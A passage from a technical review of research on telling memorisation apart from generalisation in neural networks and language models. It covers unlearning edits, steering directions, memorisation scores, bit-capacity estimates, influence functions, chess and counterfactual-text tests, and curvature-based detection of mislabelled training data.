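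The method damaged the model much more when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on records of personal information. With three copies of each record in the training data, the method cut the share of records that the model reproduced in full from 77% to 1%, but a measure of the model's usefulness fell from 0.61 to 0.22. With eight copies, the model still reproduced 84% of the records. A stricter gate, which acts only after two consecutive tokens exceed the threshold, did less damage, but the model still reproduced 35% of the records with three copies and all of them with eight.

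Even where gated steering works, it only stops the model from reproducing a passage that is still stored in the weights. Zhang and colleagues also say that where the gate acts does not prove that memorised and general text involve separate computations.

### A formula for the weights behind a memory

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for the part of a layer's weights that belongs to a particular memory. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an "engram".

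Let W be the layer's weights, X⁺ its inputs for the examples to be forgotten, and X⁻ its inputs for all the others. The component W⁺ should do the same as W on the first group and nothing on the second, so it should minimise

‖(W⁺ − W)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†,

where Σ⁺ = X⁺X⁺ᵀ, Σ⁻ = X⁻X⁻ᵀ, and † denotes a form of matrix inverse that also works when the data leave some directions unused. To erase the memory, one subtracts W⁺ from W.

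Suppose the squared activations along one input direction add up to 90 for the examples to be forgotten and 10 for the others. Along a second direction, they add up to 10 for the examples to be forgotten and 990 for the others. Suppose also that the two directions are uncorrelated in both groups. Then W⁺ contains the weights for the first direction at 90% of their original size and those for the second at 1%. Subtracting W⁺ leaves 10% of the first and 99% of the second.

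Kwon and colleagues derive the formula by requiring that W⁺ have no effect on the other examples, but the formula doesn't generally meet this condition. If the other examples use every input direction, as in the example above, only W⁺ = 0 would meet it. The researchers also describe the result as a soft filter, which is more accurate.

They also treat each layer separately and assume that the weights contained nothing important before training. That assumption is reasonable for a network that starts from random weights, but harder to justify for a language model that learns new facts by fine-tuning, because its weights already contain what it learned in earlier training. They further assume that the K-FAC matrix G is the same in all directions. This connects the formula to loss curvature, but the edit doesn't depend on it.

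In the first experiments, the "memories" were whole classes of images. Kwon and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class from a network and scored how closely the result matched a network retrained without that class, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method scored 0.930 at its standard strength and 0.984 at the best strength they found, compared with 0.956 for the best of six other methods. Once the researchers have computed a component for each of the ten classes, they can remove any of the 1,023 possible combinations by subtraction, which takes little computation.

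However, removing a class is different from removing memorised examples. An edit that removes "cat" also removes the network's ability to generalise to cats it has never seen. The formula separates weights by subject, so deleting a subject's weights removes both the general rules and the stored items for that subject.

A test on Llama-3.2-1B comes closer to memorisation. The model had been fine-tuned on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and the edit had to remove what it had learned about some of those authors. The edit lowered the score for exact memorisation from 1 to 0.028, while the best of eight methods that retrain the model reached 0.095. It also took about two minutes, while retraining took tens of minutes. But some trace of the removed authors was probably still detectable, because the edited model scored only 0.645 for privacy, compared with 0.955 for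 the best competing method and 1 for a model that had never trained on them.

The component was largest, relative to the original weights, in the gate matrices of the MLP layers and in the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to earlier ones. Editing only these matrices worked as well as editing every matrix, and editing only the others hardly worked.

### A direction between reasoning and recall

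Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for something broader than the trace of one passage or subject. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question and computed

r = average for reasoning questions − average for recall questions.

The reasoning questions included GSM8K word problems, and the recall questions included factual questions from PopQA. GPT-4o sorted a third set, MMLU-Pro, into the two groups by rating how much reasoning each question needed. In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the direction r separated the groups across subjects and languages.

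The separation was gradual, which fits the continuum view better than the title suggests. Questions that GPT-4o rated as needing more reasoning tended to have activations further along r, with rank correlations of 0.84 in a Llama model and 0.75 in a Mistral model. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the middle.

Hong and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of r to the activations at every token, positive for reasoning questions and negative for recall questions. Gemma2-9B gained the most, rising from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the recall part. On GSM8K, the four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points. The researchers knew whether each question tested reasoning or recall and tuned the strength on separate examples, so the results don't show that the right setting can be found automatically.

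Another test used 184 questions that a Llama model had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Steering the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. This gain is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy could only rise from 0 and random guessing among ten options would score about 10%.

GSM-Symbolic contains the same kinds of problem as GSM8K, but with different numbers. Suppressing r harmed performance more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the GSM8K problems in training and could partly answer them from memory.

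They use "memorisation" to mean poor performance on altered versions of familiar problems, and leave open whether this works by the same mechanism as counterfactual memorisation. They did not test recitation. The direction may therefore distinguish fact questions from problems without revealing anything about where a model stores memorised text.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether the direction stays the same when a model is trained further. This matters because a recent training method, DiRL, computes such a direction once and keeps it fixed. Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of roughly similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of the 400 items correctly, as did a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions of the activations. But a classifier that used only the words in each question got 96% right, so the direction may largely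 reflect the vocabulary of mathematics.

Nabi then examined a public version of the model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems. A newly computed direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it differed from the original. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network.

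The old direction had not vanished entirely, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have an absolute similarity of only about 0.03. Several directions can also separate the questions equally well. Within the original model, two ways of computing the direction gave directions with an average similarity of 0.85, and both classified the questions almost perfectly. Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from, so the old one might still separate the questions in the further-trained model. Nabi studied only one small model and one further-trained version of it, and didn't test whether either direction causes the model to reason or recall.

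### Training a network to keep stored items apart

Ordinary training may scatter memorised items across a network, so Maini and colleagues tried to collect them in one place with a training method they call example-tied dropout. They divided each layer's neurons into two groups. The first group was active for every example. They also assigned each training example a few neurons from the second group, which were active only when the network trained on that example. After training, they switched off the whole second group.

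The first group receives updates from every example, so it should learn what the examples share. An example's own neurons can store whatever is peculiar to it. With 10% of the training labels wrong, the results were:

| | Correct training labels learned | Wrong labels learned | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all neurons on | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, second group off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
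| MNIST, all neurons on | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, second group off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |

The 3.1% for CIFAR-10 is close to what coincidence would produce. A network that misclassifies 17.3% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the nine other classes, would match a random wrong label about 1.9% of the time. Generalisation improved slightly after the removal.

The network also lost about 9% of the training photos that had not been given wrong labels. Most of the lost photos were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. When Maini and colleagues made the first group larger, the network kept more of these photos but also more of the planted wrong labels. The size of the group therefore determines how rare a pattern can be before the network has to store it separately, and no size kept all the unusual photos while removing all the errors.

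The memorisation sinks of Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, described at the start, apply this idea to language models by reserving a set of neurons for each repeated document. When the researchers switched those neurons off, the model still predicted new text well. Predicting new text is a broader test than reasoning, so this result doesn't settle whether reasoning would survive equally well.

Other designs give a language model a separate store for facts. Apple's hierarchical memories are blocks of extra weights that the model fetches based on the prompt. Limited memory language models look facts up in an external database. DeepSeek's Engram module, which is unrelated to the *AI Engram* formula, retrieves stored vectors for short sequences of tokens.

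An experimenter can switch off the store in any of these models and repeat a set of reasoning tests, without guessing which weights hold the facts. A lower score would still be hard to interpret, because many reasoning problems need a fact or two, and a model may work badly without its store simply because it always trained with it. Supplying the necessary facts in the prompt would deal with the first problem, and switching the store off for some of the training would reduce the second.

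### What removing a part can show

If removing part of a model stops it from reciting a passage, the model needed that part, but the passage may not have been stored there. Deleting the weights that process the name "Dursley" might well stop a model from continuing the first Harry Potter novel, even if those weights contained none of its sentences. Experimenters therefore have to check what else the model loses. Damage to other passages, as in the DEL test, suggests that the part has a more general function.

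It is also inconclusive if the model can still reproduce a passage after a part is removed. If the model stores the passage in two places, removing either one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests the parts one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The retraining experiment by Maini and colleagues shows that this problem arises in practice, since most single layers were dispensable.

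Showing that part of a network holds a memory requires adding that part to a network that lacks the memory. *AI Engram* lists this test among its criteria, but most of its experiments remove components instead. Kwon and colleagues did add a component to put glasses on pictures of faces, but the network had already learned about glasses.

Huang and colleagues' paired models would allow a better test. An experimenter could take the weights suspected of storing a passage from the model trained on it and copy them into the control model, which wasn't trained on that passage. If the control model then reproduced the passage, those weights would have to contain the information it had lacked. If it didn't, the weights might still store the passage in a form that only works together with other changes made during training.

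## Telling recall from rule by behaviour and training data

Researchers can also study memorisation without searching a network's weights. They can retrain the network without certain examples, count how many bits of its training data it has stored, trace an answer back to training documents, or change a question so that a stored answer no longer fits. Merullo and colleagues found that their curvature edit harmed recitation most and logical reasoning least. The results from these other methods agree with part of that ordering but disagree with it about arithmetic.

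### Why rare cases may be worth memorising

Feldman's argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate learner may have to memorise rare cases, useless ones included, has five steps:

1. Each class of data is a mixture of subpopulations. Photos of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare.
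2. A learner often can't label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen at least one example of it.
3. In a training set of n examples, many rare subpopulations appear exactly once. The other examples don't reveal the label of such a "singleton", so the learner can fit it only by memorising it.
4. If the singleton's subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, memorising the label lowers the error on new data by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, memorising the label brings almost no benefit.
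5. A single example doesn't show how common its subpopulation is. To benefit from the useful singletons, the learner has to memorise the useless ones as well.

Feldman turns this into a bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong.

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If α is the frequency of a subpopulation,

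τ = average of α²(1 − α)^(n−1) / average of α(1 − α)^(n−1).

Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are then singletons, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. Getting all of them wrong would add 8 percentage points to the error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses gets a tenth of them right, so guessing adds about 7 points to the minimum error of about 15%.

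The argument also covers some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any other label, the learner does best to memorise it, even though it will sometimes be wrong. But if a mislabelled example belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, the learner can infer the true label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. The vision transformer's improvement after it lost its planted labels therefore doesn't contradict Feldman, since most of the mislabelled photos presumably resembled many correctly labelled ones.

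The second step is probably the weakest, because a model might work out a rare case from patterns it learned elsewhere. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's idea, arguing that memorised rare cases can also help a model with new combinations of features.

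### Retraining without the memorised examples

To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the data. About 32% of the ImageNet training photos had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Training without those photos lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random photos lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised photos therefore helped accuracy a little more than average ones, probably because many ordinary photos are redundant.

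The theory also predicts that a memorised example helps with the few new images that resemble it. Feldman and Zhang measured this as the example's influence, which is calculated like the memorisation score, but using accuracy on a test image instead of on the example itself.

In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photo had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test photo of the same class. Removing all the memorised photos in these pairs from the training set lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test photos in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so the memorised photos had helped almost exclusively with test photos that resembled them.

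Some of this benefit comes from flaws in CIFAR-100, which has many near-duplicate photos. When the influence was above 0.4, the two photos in a pair were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of pictures. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects from different sources.

A high memorisation score doesn't show whether an example is useful. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones get similar scores and differ only in whether they influence other examples. An experimenter can detect this influence only if the test set contains a similar example.

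These experiments used image classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. Leaving out a single example is also less informative for text, because much of it exists in slightly different versions. Gan and colleagues describe research on "mosaic memory", in which a language model pieces together a passage from partly overlapping copies. Removing one copy may change very little, even if the model has stored the passage.

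### The consistency score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use only the "trained without it" term of the memorisation formula in *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning*. Their consistency score is the probability that a network gets an example right after training on n other examples. Since networks get nearly all their training examples right, the memorisation score is usually close to one minus the consistency score.

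They illustrate the idea with English verbs. "Kissed" should score high, "went" low, and "sang" in between, because a learner might follow its pattern and turn an invented verb, "dring", into "drang".

The experiments used images and as many as 20,000 networks per dataset. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. Most photos scored high, and the rest were spread over lower values. The scores bunched at the low end when there was little training data and at the high end when there was a lot. Whether a photo counts as an exception therefore depends partly on how much other data the network was trained on, which fits the continuum view.

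As the training set grew, accuracy on the photos with the lowest scores instead fell below the 10% that guessing would achieve. Jiang and colleagues suspect that these photos resemble another class, so that learning the general pattern better leads the network to the wrong answer. They compare this to children who say "went" at first and switch to "goed" once they learn the regular rule.

A single training run gives a good approximation of the consistency score. The absolute correlation between the score and the number of times a network got an example wrong during training was 0.864.

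### Counting the bits a model stores

As in the two-part code described earlier, a text to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store with the model's help. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this to separate information about a particular text from general knowledge. They compare the model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of that kind of text:

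unintended memorisation = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with whichever of the two models predicts the text better.

For example, if a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 140 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. If the trained model needs 220 bits, the result is zero. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that states the value of 2^100, which has 31 digits. A reference model that can do the calculation needs few bits for the answer, so a model that outputs all 31 digits correctly gets little or no memorisation score for it. (Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison to decide where to apply gated steering.)

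To measure how much a model can store in total, Morris and colleagues trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger collections of random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, chosen independently from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. General knowledge doesn't help a model predict these strings, so any bits it saves must come from memorisation. As the collections grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.86 million weights reached about 25 million bits, or 3.65 bits per weight, which is the content of roughly 36,000 strings.

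The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the precision added only 9%. Morris and colleagues' overall estimate is 3.6, which is a lower bound because a better training method might find weights that store more. An earlier estimate, based on facts instead of random strings, was about 2 bits per weight.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with one billion weights could store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. This extrapolates to a model 50 times larger than any in the random-string experiment. It has some indirect support from a formula that uses the ratio of capacity to dataset size to predict how well an observer can tell whether a text was in the training data. Morris and colleagues fitted the formula to small models and tested it on models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion weights. Five of the six predictions were within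 four points of the measured score, and the other was off by nine.

A capacity of this size is tiny compared with a modern training set. A model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, and if it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. It can't have memorised most of its training data, but it could still have memorised many individual passages. If 50 tokens of ordinary text take 150 bits, the model could hold about 190 million such passages, provided it stored nothing else.

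Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, after removing all duplicates. Predictions on new text got worse as the dataset grew towards a model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The researchers propose that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to save space by using what passages have in common. They call this grokking, but grokking in the earlier experiments happened to one network as it trained for longer, while this comparison is between models trained on different amounts of data.

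With the largest datasets, the models completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so nearly all the successful completions came from generalisation. The much higher rates that Carlini and colleagues measured are consistent with this, because their sample was weighted towards duplicated text. A model can also store information about passages it cannot recite. In some cases, an observer could identify training passages with a score of 0.97, where guessing would score 0.5, although the model could not recite any of them.

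The results for real text depend on the choice of reference model. The researchers used reference models trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training data. If both models have memorised the same software licence, the reference model encodes it in few bits, and the method counts the smaller model's knowledge of it as generalisation. The same applies to a widely known fact such as the capital of France.

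### Tracing an answer to training documents

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document in its training data. Influence functions estimate what would happen if one document counted slightly more in training:

influence = −(gradient of the answer's log probability)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the document's loss),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of loss curvatures. Reading from the right, the document's gradient with its sign reversed is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides this push by the curvature in each direction, because the rest of the data holds the weights in place more firmly where the loss is steep. The remaining factor converts the movement of the weights into a change in the answer's log probability.

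If a document pushes the weights equally hard along two directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, they will move 100 times as far along the second. Influence functions therefore emphasise the low-curvature directions in which Merullo and colleagues found recited text. For large models, researchers estimate H with EK-FAC, a variant of the K-FAC approximation that Merullo and colleagues used.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) credit Grosse and colleagues (2023) with making the method practical for models of up to 50 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues found that the outputs of larger models depended on documents with a more abstract connection to the text.

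Ruis and colleagues used the method to compare factual questions with mathematical ones. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and gave each model 40 questions of each kind. In a typical factual question, the models had to name the world's tallest mountain and give its height. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving a linear equation. The models wrote out their working for these. For each answer, the researchers ranked the same five million training documents by their influence on it.

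The documents that influenced a model's answer to one factual question generally didn't influence its answer to another. In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence answers to other questions of the same type. For most of the slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas.

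For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared in those documents, even when they occurred elsewhere in the five million. Individual documents also tended to have less influence on the mathematical answers, relative to how much information each answer contained. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving solutions.

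The ranking is an estimate based on several approximations, such as treating the layers as independent and ignoring the attention weights. To check it, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model, then removed the most influential examples and trained it again. Accuracy dropped more than when they removed random examples. This supports the method for fine-tuning data, but not directly for the much larger pretraining data. The five million documents were also only a sample, so the source of a particular fact may not have been among them.

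Researchers can look for sources with less compute by searching the training data for word sequences that also appear in the question or answer. Ruis and colleagues cite evidence that this search misses reworded test questions, which can still raise a model's score.

### Known and unfamiliar chess positions

When the training data is secret, researchers can change the question instead. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked language models for the best move in 1,500 positions, divided equally into three groups:

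- **Known positions** had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- **Nearby positions** came from ten random legal moves by each side, and were not in the database.
- **Unfamiliar positions** had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The rules for moving pieces are the same in all three groups of positions, so a model that has learned the rules should make legal moves in all of them. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of known positions, 8.2% of nearby ones and 51.6% of unfamiliar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all made illegal moves in at least 70% of the unfamiliar positions.

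All of these models used little or no step-by-step reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning and scored each move by how much it worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, with 1,000 points for an illegal move. Reasoning cut the average loss by 77% in known positions, to 12 points, and by 65% in unfamiliar ones, to 299. The researchers suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the relative gain was smaller in unfamiliar positions, but the figures don't support this very well. The loss in unfamiliar positions fell from around 850 points to 299, a far larger absolute improvement than in known ones, and no model can have memorised good moves for random arrangements of pieces.

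The illegal moves are stronger evidence, but they have other possible causes. The models received each position as a line of text, and Pleiss and colleagues didn't try other formats, so a model may know the rules but misread an unusual board. They also counted an answer as illegal if their program could not interpret it, which happened with 14.4% of Claude's answers, nearly half of those counted as illegal. However, the overall pattern was the same when they read the moves from a second notation.

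Poor behaviour doesn't prove that a rule is absent from the weights. Liu and Lu's networks performed badly on new addition problems when most of their training labels were wrong, yet filtering revealed a nearly perfect addition rule inside them.

The researchers collected the GPT answers in September and October 2025 and the other models' answers in March 2026. They report no results for later models, or for Claude and Gemini at higher reasoning settings, so current models may be capable of lower error rates than these.

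### Real and invented details

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed the facts in a text but kept its structure. They took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten invented versions of each introduction by replacing the names, dates and numbers, following rules that kept totals correct and events in order. A model that answers only from the given text should do about equally well on the real and invented versions.

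All nine models did worse on the invented versions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, making almost 1.8 times as many errors. The other eight were open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1 families. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, the models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points.

One explanation is that a model skips the reasoning and gives the answer it memorised from the real article. Tighidet and colleagues found that when a model got an invented reasoning question wrong, its answer matched the real-world fact in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases, so direct copying is rare. But this check detects recall only when it leads to a mistake. A model could also use memorised facts to answer questions about the real article correctly, which would widen the gap without producing copied answers in the invented version.

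Part of the gap may come from something other than reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B lost 8.0 points on the reasoning questions and 7.8 on questions that only required finding a detail in the text, so unfamiliar names and numbers seem to be harder for that model to handle in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on reasoning but only 3.1 on finding details, which is better evidence that familiarity helps with the reasoning itself.

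Stored facts can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers replaced only some of the details, accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered as more were replaced. A text that mixes real and invented details about the same subject apparently reduces accuracy more than one that is entirely invented.

### Reasoning that helps recall

Step-by-step reasoning can help models recall facts as well as solve problems that need a rule, so an improvement with reasoning switched on does not show that a question tests more than recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on closed-book factual questions, most of which needed no intermediate steps. All three models did better with reasoning. When the researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question, reasoning also produced correct answers that the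 models almost never gave without it.

Two experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash help to explain this. In one, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for real reasoning. A single copy of the sentence helped less, and accuracy fell again when the filler was very long. The model can evidently use the extra tokens for computation even when the words are meaningless.

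In the other experiment, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement across repeated samples. For instance, without reasoning, the model answered wrongly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly after it received a list of the other kings. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

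A model that fails a closed-book question after the curvature edit may still have the fact in its weights but be unable to retrieve it. Merullo and colleagues could check this by letting the edited model reason before answering, or by sampling many answers to each question.

### Where arithmetic belongs

The curvature edit harmed closed-book recall more than reasoning from a text. The tracing results are consistent with this, since factual answers depended more on particular documents than mathematical solutions did.

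But the edit also harmed arithmetic at least as much as factual recall, as if the model had memorised sums. Tracing groups arithmetic with reasoning, because the same documents influence many different calculations. In MemoReason, all nine models lost fewer points on arithmetic questions (1.4 to 7.2) than on questions that required non-numerical inference (7.4 to 15.7). Yet inference from a text resembles the open-book questions on which the edited model did almost as well as before.

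These findings are compatible if, as suggested earlier, the edit removes a general mechanism for arithmetic that ordinary text rarely uses. Any document that teaches the procedure would then influence many different sums. The tracing results do not prove this, for two reasons.

One is that Ruis and colleagues calculated influence on the whole written solution. One of their examples begins "First, let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses". Documents with similar wording could influence every such solution, even if the model looked up each result in a memorised table. In the clearest failure after the curvature edit, by contrast, the model set out the steps correctly but got a final sum wrong.

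The other difficulty is that simple sums are common. Thousands of documents probably contain 7 − 4 = 3, so no single one would have much influence on a model that had memorised the sum. Measuring influence on the digits of the result alone, for sums of five-digit numbers that rarely occur in text, would avoid both difficulties.

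## Using the separation to debug and repair models

Engineers with a faulty model can sometimes use these methods without settling whether a particular ability, such as arithmetic, is memorised. They may only need to find wrong labels in the training data, predict how a fine-tuned model will do on new questions, or correct a fact without damaging anything else. Researchers have published few applied tests. Most of those below come from the people who proposed the method and use public benchmarks rather than faults in a working product.

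### Finding bad training data

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, score each training image by how sharply the loss curves under slight changes to its pixels. Unlike the curvature in earlier sections, this is measured with the weights held fixed. A high score suggests memorisation. Suppose a handwritten 9 has the label "4". Nearly all similar images have the label "9", so the network's output has to change sharply near this one to fit the wrong label.

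The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels form a matrix, and the score is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Squaring stops upward and downward curvature from cancelling. Eigenvalues of 3 and −3 add up to 0, but their squares add up to 18. Garg and colleagues estimate the score without computing the matrix:

1. Raise or lower every pixel by a small amount, choosing the direction at random.
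2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels before and after this change.
3. Take the squared length of the difference between the two gradients.
4. Average the result over several random changes and over all passes through the training data.

The curvature is averaged over training because it rises until the network starts to overfit and then falls. Once a network is nearly certain of an answer, a small change to the image hardly affects the loss, even if the label is wrong.

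The method needs one training run, while Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks to estimate their memorisation scores. The two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because even two lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. This baseline is lower for lists dominated by a few large values, and an older curvature method reached only 0.17 on CIFAR-100, so the new score does capture some of what Feldman and Zhang measured. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that cosine similarity doesn't establish agreement on individual images, and they chose the size of the pixel change by comparing their results with Feldman and Zhang's.

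Their test with planted errors is more convincing. They gave between 1% and 10% of the training images a random wrong label and used the AUC to measure how well the scores picked these images out.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% wrong | CIFAR-10, 10% wrong | CIFAR-100, 1% wrong | CIFAR-100, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input curvature | 97.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 84.3% |
| Forgetting time | 94.5% | 90.0% | 94.8% | 91.0% |
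| Confident Learning | 92.4% | 93.4% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Curvature and forgetting time | 97.5% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 91.9% |

Forgetting time measures how soon a network forgets an example when training continues without it, and Confident Learning flags labels that conflict with predicted probabilities. Curvature was nearly perfect on MNIST, and it did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100. Combining curvature with forgetting time worked best.

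Even with a high AUC, an engineer may have to check many correctly labelled images. Suppose 500 of 50,000 images have wrong labels, and a cutoff catches 90% of them while also flagging 5% of the correctly labelled images. Of the 2,925 flagged images, only 450, or about 15%, are mislabelled.

The method also found faults that nobody had planted. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 45 of the 100 highest-scoring ImageNet photos belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. But the method also gave high scores to images of dark, low-contrast clothes in FashionMNIST, which are not errors.

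Wrong labels may be easier to detect when they are random than when they come from real mistakes. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) points out that human mistakes depend on what an image shows, so a network may learn them as a pattern. If annotators regularly label dark deer as horses, a network can learn this rule from many examples without any single photo looking memorised.

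Other checks need less computation or are more direct. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes how an example's average loss over all training passes can stand in for its memorisation score, without extra gradient computation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranks suspect labels by each example's influence on its own loss. *f-INE* (2025) also uses influence instead of curvature, and tests it on a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with biased instructions planted in the fine-tuning data.

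The closest test of input curvature on language models concerns unlearning, which means removing the effect of chosen training data. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can, so *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson, 2025) replaces some tokens with others that have similar embeddings. It computes the model's loss on several altered versions of a passage, and a classifier uses the pattern of losses to predict whether the model has retained the passage, unlearned it or never seen it. The version published in 2026 reports an AUC of 82% across the three groups.

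The loss was flat around unlearned passages and sharper around both retained and unseen ones. Flatness is therefore a sign of the unlearning procedure more than of memorisation, and high curvature alone would not distinguish a memorised passage from a new one. The classifier also needs up to 1,000 labelled examples per benchmark.

*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found a similar limit in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It reports that a model starts to memorise at about the point in training where the curvature around training images separates from the curvature around validation images. But the curvature around individual images did not reflect their copy counts. Input curvature may therefore work better as a warning about a whole model than as a label for single images.

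### Predicting generalisation during fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model can answer every training question correctly and still do badly on new ones. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) use a model's answers to training questions, before it memorises their solutions, to predict how well it will do on new questions. They use maths problems, which have one correct answer but many possible written solutions. A model that reaches the right answer in its own words has probably learned more than one that can only reproduce the training solution.

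They treat a solution as memorised when the model's perplexity on it falls below a threshold p. Pre-memorisation accuracy is then

the smaller of (best accuracy so far while perplexity was above p) and (current accuracy).

Here are two invented problems, with p set to 1.1:

| Pass through the data | Problem A: accuracy | Problem A: perplexity | Problem B: accuracy | Problem B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
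| 1 | 60% | 1.80 | 10% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.40 | 20% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.02 | 100% | 1.02 |

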